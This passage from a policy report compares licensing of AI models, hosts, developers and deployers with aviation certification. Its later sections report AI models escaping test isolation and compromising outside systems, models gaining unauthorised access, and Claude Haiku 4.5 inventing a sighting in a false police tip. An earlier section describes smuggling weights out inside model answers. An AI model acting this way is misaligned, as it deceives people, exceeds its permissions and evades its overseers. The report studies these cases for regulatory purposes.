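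Copies are also poor backups for one another. If two independent systems each miss one error in 100, both will miss about one error in 10,000. But if a hospital uses one copy of a model to write a letter and another to check it, the two may fail together almost once in 100 cases.

Conformity tests can't find a flaw that every copy shares, because the reference copy has it too. The regulator would have to look for such flaws when approving the design, and then rely on reports from users, much as the FAA relies on defect reports.

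Repairs are easier than in aviation, at least when the developer hosts the model. Engineers who reproduce a fault on one copy can expect to find it on the rest, and they can replace every copy without sending a mechanic to each one. But a bad update can spread just as fast. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a faulty update. A regulator could limit this danger by requiring hosts to try each update on a small share of users first.

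### Theft as unlicensed production

A thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product, whereas one who stole the drawings of an airliner would still need a factory, suppliers and skilled workers to build it. Sending the weights would take 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, or about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second. The thief would also need computers to run the model, but fewer than training requires. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that the company ran its full set of tests for hosts on two servers with eight Nvidia chips each.

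A stolen copy of an approved model would pass a hash check and, if the thief ran it properly, perform exactly like the original. It would meet a production certificate's requirement to conform to the approved design. The thief could then remove its safeguards or make more copies.

Aviation law can restrict production partly because airliners are hard to build and hide. An airline can't fly passengers without using airports, where inspectors can ask for an aircraft's papers. A stolen model can run in any building with enough computers, and the developer may not notice the theft because it still has the original. The regulator would have no certificate to suspend and might not know where the copy was. Penalties, including those for data centres that breach security duties, would therefore work mainly by giving developers and hosts a reason to guard the weights.

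One proposed defence against weight theft uses the same comparisons as the conformity tests. A thief with access to a host's computers might hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers, so that they leave the data centre with normal traffic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes comparing the answers with those the model should have produced, which would leave less room for hidden data. This would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk, and it would be irrelevant if the developer had lawfully published them.

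### What could replace the production certificate?

Approval of a host's serving system is the nearest substitute for a production certificate. The host would record the precision, chips, software versions, message formats and default settings it uses for each approved model. It would test each installation before opening it to customers, repeat the tests after every change and monitor the results between tests. Once the regulator had approved this system, the host could open new installations without an inspection. Without that approval, each installation would need one, as each aircraft does when a manufacturer builds under a type certificate alone.

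The host would also be responsible for its suppliers, as a production certificate holder is. It would have to detect and correct a compiler fault even if another company wrote the compiler.

Moonshot's newer set of tests takes about 15 hours on the two servers. It checks a host's settings and then the model's performance in mathematics, programming, tool use and reading images. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so that they can correct their software before release. A large host could run the full set for each major change and the less demanding statistical tests every hour. But the regulator would have to add safety tests, because none of Moonshot's tests checks whether a host has weakened the model's refusals.

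The regulator could also control who holds copies. A production certificate limits who may build an aircraft, and a register of approved holders would similarly limit who may keep and run the model's weights. It should list companies and sites rather than individual copies, since hosts create and delete copies as demand changes. The register would reduce the number of places to guard. If weights were stolen, investigators could start with the listed holders, though the register would not identify the thief. It also would not show whether approved holders ran the model correctly.

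Approving the training process would be a weaker substitute for the production certificate. A factory repeats its process for every aircraft, so good procedures are evidence that the next one will be built correctly, whereas a developer trains a model once and then copies it. The main benefit would be protection against tampering. If someone slipped harmful examples into the training data, the altered weights would become the approved reference, and hash checks would confirm only that each copy matched them. Good records and restricted access could prevent this or help investigators trace it. These controls would fit better in the design approval or in an approval of the developer as an organisation.

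| Problem | Hash of the weights | Approved serving system | Register of holders | Approved training process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A host substitutes a cheaper model | Detects it only with access to the host's computers | Usually detects it | No help | No help |
| Faulty software or settings | No help | Usually detects them | No help | No help |
| A flaw in the approved weights | No help | No help if the reference has it too | Shows whom to warn | May prevent it |
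| Tampering during training | No help | No help if the reference has it too | No help | May prevent or reveal it |
| Theft of the weights | Can identify a copy that someone finds | Little help | Reduces the places to guard | No help after training |

Approving hosts separately would also let the regulator target penalties more precisely. If one host served a model badly, the regulator could suspend that host's approval while customers moved to another. If the weights were dangerous, it would have to act against the design approval and order every host to stop serving the model.

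## Should the licence go to the model or to its developer?

A regulator could license a company to develop frontier models, instead of or in addition to approving each model it trains. Aviation authorities approve both designs and organisations, and an approved organisation may take some decisions without seeking approval each time. The case for licensing AI developers is stronger where the danger comes from how a company works than where it comes from what a particular model can do.

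### How aviation approves an organisation

The production certificate is the main American example. The eCFR rules require a manufacturer to have a quality manual and an accountable manager, and to keep quality records for at least five years, or ten for critical components. It must also have procedures for tracing faulty products that have left the factory and for helping the design approval holder deal with failures in service. It needs the FAA's permission before it moves a factory. These rules help the FAA judge whether the manufacturer will notice and correct its own mistakes.

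The United States has no working equivalent for designers. *49 U.S.C. § 44702* still lists the design organization certificate that Congress added in 2003. But the Code's amendment notes show that Congress deleted the subsection on these certificates in December 2020, in the law it passed after the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, and replaced it with a duty on manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about large airliners. The FAA does delegate work to private persons, but it can withdraw a delegation at any time, so a company has less security than a certificate would give it.

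In the European Union, a company that wants a type certificate for an airliner normally needs a design organisation approval from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA. Under EASA's *21.A.231 Scope*, the company must run a "design management system" for which a single manager is accountable. The system must:

- identify hazards in the company's work and measure whether its remedies are effective;
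- provide an independent check of the evidence that a design meets the rules;
- monitor whether the company follows its own procedures, and report failures to the accountable manager;
- control work done by partners and subcontractors.

In return, the company gets what the rules call privileges. The UK CAA's *21.A.263 Privileges* lets an approved company classify design changes as major or minor, approve the minor ones and approve certain major repairs. The company must record each classification, and EASA can check a sample. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/897* (2019) extended the privileges to certain major changes, partly to reduce paperwork. EASA says a company can use its privileges only within the terms of its approval, and never to approve another company's design. A completely new aircraft still needs a type certificate from the agency.

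A similar approval for AI developers would make frequent changes easier to handle. An approved developer could classify its own changes, approve a new system prompt or a stricter safety filter, and keep records for the regulator to sample. Under the European rule, the developer could not approve a fine-tune that a customer had designed.

### The case for regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on frontier AI should apply to companies based on their spending, rather than to models based on their technical properties. Its main example of the older, model-based approach is SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Shortly before the veto, OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before answering, and a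 much smaller version, o1-mini. o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, but its training almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

Models like o1 perform better with more computing power to answer a question, so training compute has become a poorer guide to their abilities. It is also harder to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the compute used to generate artificial training data, or a training run that failed and had to restart. Another difficulty arises if a model above the compute threshold produces a more efficient design for a model below it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that leaving repeated calculations and abandoned versions out of the count would let developers avoid oversight of much of their work.

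A law that applies to models must also define what counts as a new model, which is difficult when developers keep fine-tuning and combining existing ones. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's alternative, a developer would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies across all its models. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to increase abilities or risks substantially, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new product.

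The paper's other main argument concerns dangers that inspecting one model would miss. A foreign government could steal a training method and use it to build its own models. An employee could sabotage a safety system, or the company could quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent this. Two models could also be more dangerous together than apart. In one of the paper's examples, a powerful agent has no secret information about biological weapons, but a weaker model at the same company does.

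Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, whose products can become risky overnight if the bank's internal processes fail. A drug that has left the factory usually cannot become more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does later. An airliner is more like the drug in this respect. Its manufacturer has continuing duties but cannot rebuild the whole fleet overnight. A developer that hosts its own model can change it for every customer at once, so the regulator has more reason to examine the company as well as the product.

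This does not settle who should hold a licence. The paper is mainly about which developers a law should cover, and leaves open what the law should require of them. It describes options ranging from publishing safety information to supervision as strict as that of nuclear power stations, with site licences and continuous inspections. A law could use spending to decide which companies it covers and still require those companies to get approval for each model.

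### The case for approving each model

Even a well-run developer can make a dangerous model. Unlike a factory repeating an approved design, a developer training a new generation of models is trying to produce abilities that no earlier model had. Its record is evidence that it tests carefully and keeps its promises, but not of what its next model will do. In the fine-tuning experiments on GPT-4o, a small change in training data greatly altered the model's behaviour, and a competent company could make such a change by accident.

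In aviation, too, experienced manufacturers still need product checks. Boeing was long established when it designed the 737 Max. Amodei's plan for AI also relies on checks of each frontier model.

Approving a developer also requires a standard for good practice. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the American advocacy group ARI, points out that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. It adds that each of the three leading developers weakened or worked around its own safety commitments over the previous two years. If the regulator approved whatever procedures a company wrote, the company could later relax the rules it was licensed to follow.

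Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a law triggered by dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for them. This is a good argument against waiting for evidence of danger before regulating a model, but a much weaker one against compulsory tests for every model above a compute threshold, since a developer could not avoid those tests by remaining ignorant of its model's abilities.

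They also discuss two weaknesses in their own approach. A company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, but courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one. The harder problem is that dangerous abilities may spread to small developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that rules for the largest companies would still be needed if this happens, but admit that they don't have a very good answer for models behind the frontier.

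### Where the thresholds fall

Anthropic's June 2026 framework combines a test of the model with a test of the company. It covers a developer only if both of these are true:

- it develops models that take more than 10²⁵ operations to train;
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The spending test covers a rich laboratory that has not yet sold anything, but neither test covers a small company with a very capable model. Anthropic suggests that an agency review the criteria at least once a year. It also suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may become necessary as training gets cheaper.

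California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act use a higher compute threshold but do not exempt smaller developers completely. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer" and has some duties. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties.

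New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

| | Anthropic's framework | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ |
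| Company size for full duties | Over $500 million in AI revenue, or over $1 billion in yearly research spending | Over $500 million in gross revenue | Over $500 million in gross revenue |
| Developers below that size | No duties | Lighter duties | Lighter duties |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |

The original RAISE Act measured a developer's size by spending. It covered developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The change to revenue brought New York into line with California but moved the law away from Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach. A company can spend heavily on a dangerous model years before it has much revenue. The revenue test also uses the previous year's figures, so a fast-growing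 company may not take on its full duties for months. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would instead cover a company that spent more than $1 billion last year or plans to do so this year.

Who is covered also depends on how the rules treat affiliates and gross revenue. A supermarket group with $10 billion in sales would become a large frontier developer under the state laws if it trained one model above the compute threshold. Under Anthropic's framework, it would have no duties unless its AI business alone met one of the financial tests.

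Thresholds also need updating. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the European Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself, whereas SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. The Center wants CAISI, the federal testing centre, to develop a definition that is based on abilities and changes over time. The RAISE Act will give New York's Department of Financial Services wide rulemaking power, which California's agency lacks under SB 53. Federal officials could challenge both laws, because a presidential order directs agencies to oppose state AI rules that they consider too burdensome.

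### How close is New York to licensing developers?

The RAISE Act requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* lists what the framework must cover, including security for unreleased weights, outside assessments and internal use of models. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risks from internal use, every three months or on another agreed schedule.

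These subjects are similar to those covered by an aviation organisation approval, and they include several of the dangers that Ball and Ramakrishnan say model rules miss. But the FAA must approve a manufacturer's quality manual before issuing a production certificate, while a New York developer writes its own framework and doesn't need the state to approve it. Failing to follow the framework is a violation, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

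New York also forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires the statement to contain the same kind of basic details as registration under the FRONTIER Act. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or other important information changes, and must pay a share of the regulator's costs. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day. The statement resembles a licence because the developer may not operate without it, but the state does not examine whether the developer is competent.

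Two other New York bills would add some of that examination. One State Senate bill concerns outside verification that developers follow their frameworks. The other would have the state set minimum standards for the frameworks, and was in committee in May 2026, according to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026). Together, they would bring New York much closer to an organisation approval, in which the state sets the standard and an outside party checks that the company meets it.

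### A developer that falls outside

Suppose a start-up trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 60 trillion tokens. Using the European Commission's approximation, its training compute is:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (6 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations

This amount of compute is 18 times Anthropic's threshold and almost twice the states' threshold. At Salvador's 2024 estimate of at least $150 million for 10²⁶ operations, the training would cost about $270 million. The start-up has no affiliates and has $80 million in revenue, all from AI. It spent $100 million, $250 million and $700 million on AI development over the past three years, and plans to spend $900 million this year.

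| Rule | Result for the start-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Outside: revenue and yearly spending are both too low |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law | Outside: neither last year's spending nor this year's plan exceeds $1 billion |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | A frontier developer, but not a large one |
| Original RAISE Act | Covered, because of its spending on compute |
| FRONTIER Act | A large developer that must register, but need not hire a licensed evaluator |

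In New York, the start-up would have to publish basic information about the model, such as its release date and intended uses. It would also have to report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It would not have to publish a safety framework or the results of any risk assessments. The clause that lets the attorney general seek penalties of up to $3 million covers only large frontier developers, so it would not apply even if the start-up failed to report an incident.

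The start-up's model might be harmless, since compute is only a rough guide to ability. But if a larger company trained an identical model, both states would require that company to assess and manage the model's catastrophic risks.

### Using both approvals

A better arrangement would require approval of every model above the compute threshold, whatever the size of its developer, and scale the developer's duties to its work. EASA similarly requires a design organisation's management system to suit its size and the complexity and hazards of its activities. A small company doing low-risk work can use a simple method of assessing risk and may not need a safety board. The start-up might need only a few named managers and an outside security check, but its model would face the same tests for dangerous abilities as Google's.

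Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a compromise that would fit this arrangement. A company that trained even one model above a compute or cost threshold would be regulated as a whole, including its security and its internal use of other models. This would close the gap for the start-up, but compute would still be hard to measure. A company that made dangerous models with little compute would still escape regulation, so the regulator would also need the power to regulate particular developers based on evidence of what their models can do.

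The developer's approval should come before a large training run, because theft, sabotage and internal use can all cause harm before release. The model's approval would come later, when there is a finished model to test. A developer with a good record could earn the right to approve minor changes itself, but not a new generation of models.

As with hosts, separate approvals for a model and its developer would let the regulator choose a narrower penalty. If one model proved dangerous, the regulator could withdraw that model's approval and leave the developer's other products alone. If the developer had falsified its tests or neglected security, the regulator could stop new training runs and take away its right to approve changes. Existing models could stay in service under closer supervision if the regulator still trusted the evidence for them, so a hospital, for example, would not lose its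 letter-writing system because of a fault in its supplier's record-keeping.

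## Who plays the airline when an AI model is in use?

An approved model from an approved developer can still do harm if the organisation running it is careless. In aviation, the FAA addresses this risk by examining how an airline will fly before issuing it an operating certificate. In AI, several companies may share the airline's work, or one developer may do all of it.

### What an airline must show

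Under eCFR's *Part 119*, an airline must apply for its certificate at least 90 days before it plans to start flying. It needs a full-time director of safety, director of operations, chief pilot, director of maintenance and chief inspector. If the airline uses large aircraft, its director of operations must hold an airline transport pilot certificate and have spent at least three of the last six years in a post with control over flights by large aircraft. The airline must tell the FAA within ten days if any of these managers changes. The FAA can refuse a certificate if the airline plans to give a key post to someone who helped cause another airline to lose its certificate.

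The FAA also writes operating limits for each airline, called operations specifications. They list the permitted kinds of flight, the routes, the airports, and every aircraft by registration and serial number. The airline may not use an unlisted aircraft or airport. The limits also set how often the airline must inspect and overhaul its equipment, and other rules require maintenance and training programmes. Before approval, the airline conducts proving tests under the rules that would apply if it already had its certificate.

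After certifying an airline, the FAA may inspect it at any time or place, and can suspend its certificate if it withholds a required record. An airline that stops a scheduled service for more than 30 days must give five days' notice before resuming it, so that the FAA can re-examine the company. The FAA can also tighten an airline's operating limits without suspending the certificate. It normally gives the airline at least seven days to comment and 30 days before the change takes effect, but in an emergency the change applies on the day the airline is notified.

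Private flying has much lighter rules. The owner of a light aircraft needs a pilot's certificate and an airworthy aircraft, but doesn't need a director of safety, a list of approved airports or proving tests. Part 119 also generally exempts training flights, crop dusting, banner towing and aerial photography. But an operator that sells no seats to the public generally still needs a certificate if its aeroplane has at least 20 passenger seats or can carry 6,000 pounds.

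### Who controls the operation?

Suppose a software company builds a letter-writing system for a hospital, another company hosts the model behind it, and the hospital's staff use the system. The software company and the hospital are both deployers because they put the model to use. Each of the three organisations does part of an airline's job.

Airlines face a similar question when one supplies another with an aircraft and its crew, an arrangement called a wet lease. The FAA examines the contract, decides which party has operational control, and amends both airlines' operating limits as needed. It considers the five factors in the table and anything else it finds relevant.

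| FAA's factor | Counterpart in the letter-writing system | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Crew and training | The staff who check letters, and their training | Hospital |
| Airworthiness and maintenance | Keeping the model, prompts and filters as approved | Host for the model, software company for the rest |
| Dispatch | Deciding which letters the system may write or send | Hospital, within options set by the software company |
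| Servicing | Computing power and daily running | Host |
| Scheduling | Deciding when and how heavily to use the system | Hospital |

A host can cut off a service within seconds, and a regulator would have far fewer hosts than deployers to inspect. But a host that serves thousands of products can't tell whether a doctor reads each letter, or what a mistake would do to a patient. Approving the host's serving system would cover the work it does control.

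The software company knows the prompts, filters and tools, and one approval of its product could cover hundreds of hospitals. But it cannot make those hospitals train their staff or give their doctors enough time to read the letters.

The hospital is the closest match to an airline, because it decides what the system does to patients and can stop using it. But it has less technical knowledge than an airline, which employs mechanics and has the manufacturer's maintenance instructions for the aircraft it flies. A hospital would need a manual from the software company and notice of every change to the model. If the software company offered the system directly to patients, it would make all these decisions itself and would fill the airline's role.

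OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* applies a similar principle to cybersecurity and recommends that governments require developers, hosts, deployers and users to secure the systems each controls. Aviation rules go further by naming one party with operational control, which makes it harder for each company to assume that another is checking.

### Providers and deployers under the EU's AI Act

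The EU's AI Act already divides duties between an AI system's "provider" and its "deployer". The provider is broadly the company that markets the system under its own name, as with general-purpose models. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. Someone who uses it for personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer, much as most private flying falls outside the airline rules. In the example, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The developer of the underlying model has separate duties.

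Most of the duties apply to uses that the Act classes as high-risk. These include sorting emergency patients by urgency, but not writing ordinary letters. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, document the design, run a quality system and monitor performance after sale. It must also have the system assessed against the rules before selling it, and for most listed uses it may do the assessment itself.

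The deployer of a high-risk system must:

- follow the provider's instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and alert the authorities if it poses a serious risk;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

Public bodies and some private companies must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they first use such a system.

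These duties resemble parts of an airline's job, but a deployer does not need a certificate, so it has no proving tests to pass and no regulator examines its managers before it starts. But the Act prevents a deployer from avoiding the heavier duties by changing what a system is for. If the hospital used its letter-writing system to decide which emergency patients to treat first, it would become the provider of a high-risk system.

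The timetable is staggered:

| Rules | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring, for providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

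Europe will therefore have little evidence before 2028 on whether deployers can carry out airline-like duties without a licence.

### A licence for high-stakes uses

Licensing every deployer would overwhelm a regulator. If 100,000 organisations applied and each application took an official one week, the first round would take about 2,200 officials a year, assuming each works 46 weeks. Every new model or tool could then require another review. Most of the effort would go on uses such as summarising meetings, where a mistake seldom does serious harm. A regulator short of staff might start approving applications without checking them.

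Microsoft's reviews give some idea of the workload under a narrower licensing system. Smith reported in 2023 that the company had completed roughly 600 reviews of sensitive AI uses since 2019, almost 150 of them in the previous 11 months. A regulator would have to examine many companies, but it could manage if the law required licences only for a short list of dangerous uses.

For example, a hospital might want AI to sort emergency patients without a nurse checking each decision. To get a licence, the hospital would name a manager with authority to switch the system off and a separate safety manager. Its operating limits would specify the approved model version, the departments that could use it and the cases that must go to a nurse. For the proving test, the system would run alongside the nurses for several months without affecting anyone's treatment. If the regulator granted the licence,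 inspectors could later examine the logs, compare results across groups of patients, and narrow the limits if the error rate rose. The hospital's letter-writing system would need no licence as long as a doctor read every letter.

A list based on purposes will miss a general-purpose agent that moves into dangerous work without anyone planning it. An agent that browses the web might reach a bank, a court or a police force within an hour. The law could also require a licence for systems that take many actions on outside websites without human review. The cut-off could depend on the number and kind of actions, as aviation's cut-off for private operators depends on seats and payload.

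### The developer as its own airline

The leading AI developers train models, host them and offer them directly to the public. They also use new models internally before release, when there is no outside deployer.

This internal use has already affected other organisations. OpenAI reported that its models, running with reduced safeguards during a cybersecurity test, got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to target. Separately, models including Anthropic's Mythos 5 gained unauthorised access to real systems in pre-release tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. A written decision on who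 had operational control, like the one the FAA makes for a wet lease, might have prevented that misunderstanding.

The safety testing company Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model come too late. It warns that a misaligned model could run without authorisation inside the company or tamper with the training of its successor, and that many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. An operating certificate covers such monitoring and procedures, so a developer should need one before its staff start using a powerful new model.

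Copying the aviation rules literally would leave this gap open, because Part 119 exempts most training flights. The EU's AI Act similarly excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. An exemption makes sense for a test that can affect only the people running it, but a model tested with live internet access can affect anyone with a website.

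Combining the roles also removes an independent customer who can reject the product. An airline employs its own pilots and engineers, and it suffers if an aircraft proves unsafe. It can refuse delivery, keep its older aircraft or buy from a competitor, and it gives the regulator a source of information outside the manufacturer. Boeing and United Air Lines belonged to the same group until a 1934 law separated airlines with mail contracts from manufacturers. Congress passed that law out of concern about collusion rather than safety.

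A hospital or other outside customer can decline to use an AI developer's new model, but it cannot stop the developer from using that model internally or offering it to the public. When a developer acts as its own airline, the executives who decide whether the model is safe enough are also responsible for the revenue it would bring in.

### OpenAI's internal reviews

OpenAI has tried to create some separation within the company. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public, with a review before each move. During research, models train without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Before and during staff use, the company tests whether the model behaves as intended (its alignment) and monitors what it does. For public release, it adds protection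 against misuse.

These stages roughly match a prototype in its hangar, a test flight and commercial service. The reviews give OpenAI two formal chances to refuse a model, one of them before staff start using it, but the power to refuse still belongs to OpenAI itself. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders may reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

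In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as reported in the Otago Daily Times article *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. The cancellation is evidence that internal review can stop a product, but it doesn't show that the company would do the same if a competitor were about to overtake it or if the evidence of danger were less clear.

OpenAI also wants developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says it will be hard to make this evidence as rigorous as aviation's, because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complexity. The risk assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote partly to comply with the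 EU's AI Act, cover models released outside the company but only some internal uses.

### Assessors inside the companies

Both companies have recently let outside assessors work inside them. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the assessors' reports but cannot veto the reports.

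OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with agreements covering the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the company will send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Their work covers training, testing and internal use, and they may explain publicly what they could not examine. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

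These assessors can learn far more than a company that receives only a finished model. METR had already examined developers' internal models and monitoring, but its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says the companies approved which private information METR could publish. An assessor on site is more likely to discover something that a company did not think to disclose.

OpenAI's assessors still have much less freedom than an FAA inspector. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company has not approved in advance. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors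 may ask to speak to other employees, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of organisations but judged that the pilot programme fell short of Altman's September promise of employee-level access.

Even with wider access, assessors would lack an airline's power to refuse the model. They can publish warnings, which may have political effects. NPR reports that a recent METR assessment of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research led to calls for new regulation. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that such assessments may achieve little if developers ignore the findings when making decisions. A regulator could solve this by requiring assessors to report to it directly and by using its power to delay a model's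 internal use or release. The developer would also need to lose the right to end an assessment that was going badly.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false murder tip to the police. Anthropic had asked the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page belonged to a site where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. The model filled in the site's form and claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site gave no description.

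Anthropic had told its Claude model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's report as saying that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". Anthropic found the false tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Their system had marked the tip as spam, so no detective received it.

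Anthropic was the developer, host and operator in this case, so every approval in the table would have been its own.

| Approval | What the incident suggests | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Model design | The model invented a sighting, and other copies might do the same | Defect report and further tests |
| Serving system | No sign that the host ran the model incorrectly | None |
| Developer's organisation | Its controls on testing failed | Audit of its testing procedures |
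| Operating certificate | The operator allowed live forms and missed the submission for 72 days | Immediate limits on internet access |

Anthropic's operating certificate would have been most at risk, because the company chose to let the model act on random live websites, wrote instructions that left a gap, and failed to notice the result. Different operating limits, such as using copies of the websites or blocking the model from submitting forms, could have prevented the tip without any change to the weights. Whether the model or a human supervisor should also have needed a pilot's licence is a separate question.

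The model's approval could also be at risk. Anthropic was already selling Haiku 4.5 to businesses, so a tendency to invent evidence would matter to its customers. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other cases, some of which involved models working around restrictions. A regulator would want to know whether customers' versions behaved the same way before deciding whether to restrict the design.

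A strict deadline for reporting incidents would have helped only a little. Aviation's 24-hour deadline starts when a defect is discovered, so a similar rule would have cut about eight of the nine days between Anthropic finding the tip and telling the police. Only closer monitoring by the operator could have shortened the 72 days before Anthropic found the tip.

Revoking the certificate would have been excessive for a single tip that reached no detective. The FAA's emergency power to change an airline's operating limits is a better precedent. Anthropic did something similar voluntarily by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. Under an operating certificate, the regulator would have decided when to restore access.

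If a marketing firm had given Haiku 4.5 the same task and instructions, the firm would have risked losing its operating certificate instead. Anthropic would still have had to investigate the model, but it might never have learned of the tip, because the firm would have owned the logs where the tip was found. Such a firm's licence would therefore need to require it to report incidents to the developer as well as the regulator.

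## Who plays the pilot: the user, a supervisor or the model?

The FAA examines pilots individually because an airline with good managers and airworthy aircraft still needs competent people in the cockpit. In AI, the work closest to a pilot's might fall to the person typing a request, an employee watching a group of agents, or the model itself. Regulators of drones and self-driving cars, facing a similar choice, have mostly moved the pilot's or driver's duties to companies and have not licensed the machine.

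### What an airman certificate tests

An American airline captain must hold an airline transport pilot certificate, which requires a written test, a flight test and normally at least 1,500 hours of flying. A doctor examines the captain every year, or every six months from the age of 40. The FAA lists medical certificates separately from airman certificates, so illness can ground a competent pilot. Captains also take a flight check every year, with another check or a simulator session in between, and must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days.

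*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) describes a similar pattern for drivers and nuclear plant operators, who pass tests, build up experience and can lose their licence if they become unfit.

These checks assume that a licence belongs to one person, who passed the test and will do the flying, can fly only one aircraft at a time, and has a career to lose. Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues (2024), in *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, quote the FAA rule that makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and the "final authority" on its operation.

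| Check | Airline captain | Supervisor of AI agents | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Written test | Test on the system's limits and common faults | Easy to test, but the answers may be in the training data |
| Skill | Flight test | Exercise with planted errors | Very large numbers of test tasks |
| Experience | Flying hours | Shifts alongside an experienced colleague | Supervised use, of doubtful value once the weights change |
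| Fitness | Medical examination | Limits on tiredness and workload | No body to examine, only chips, software and settings |
| Recurrent checks | At least yearly | After each major change to the system | After each change to the model, its tools or its task |
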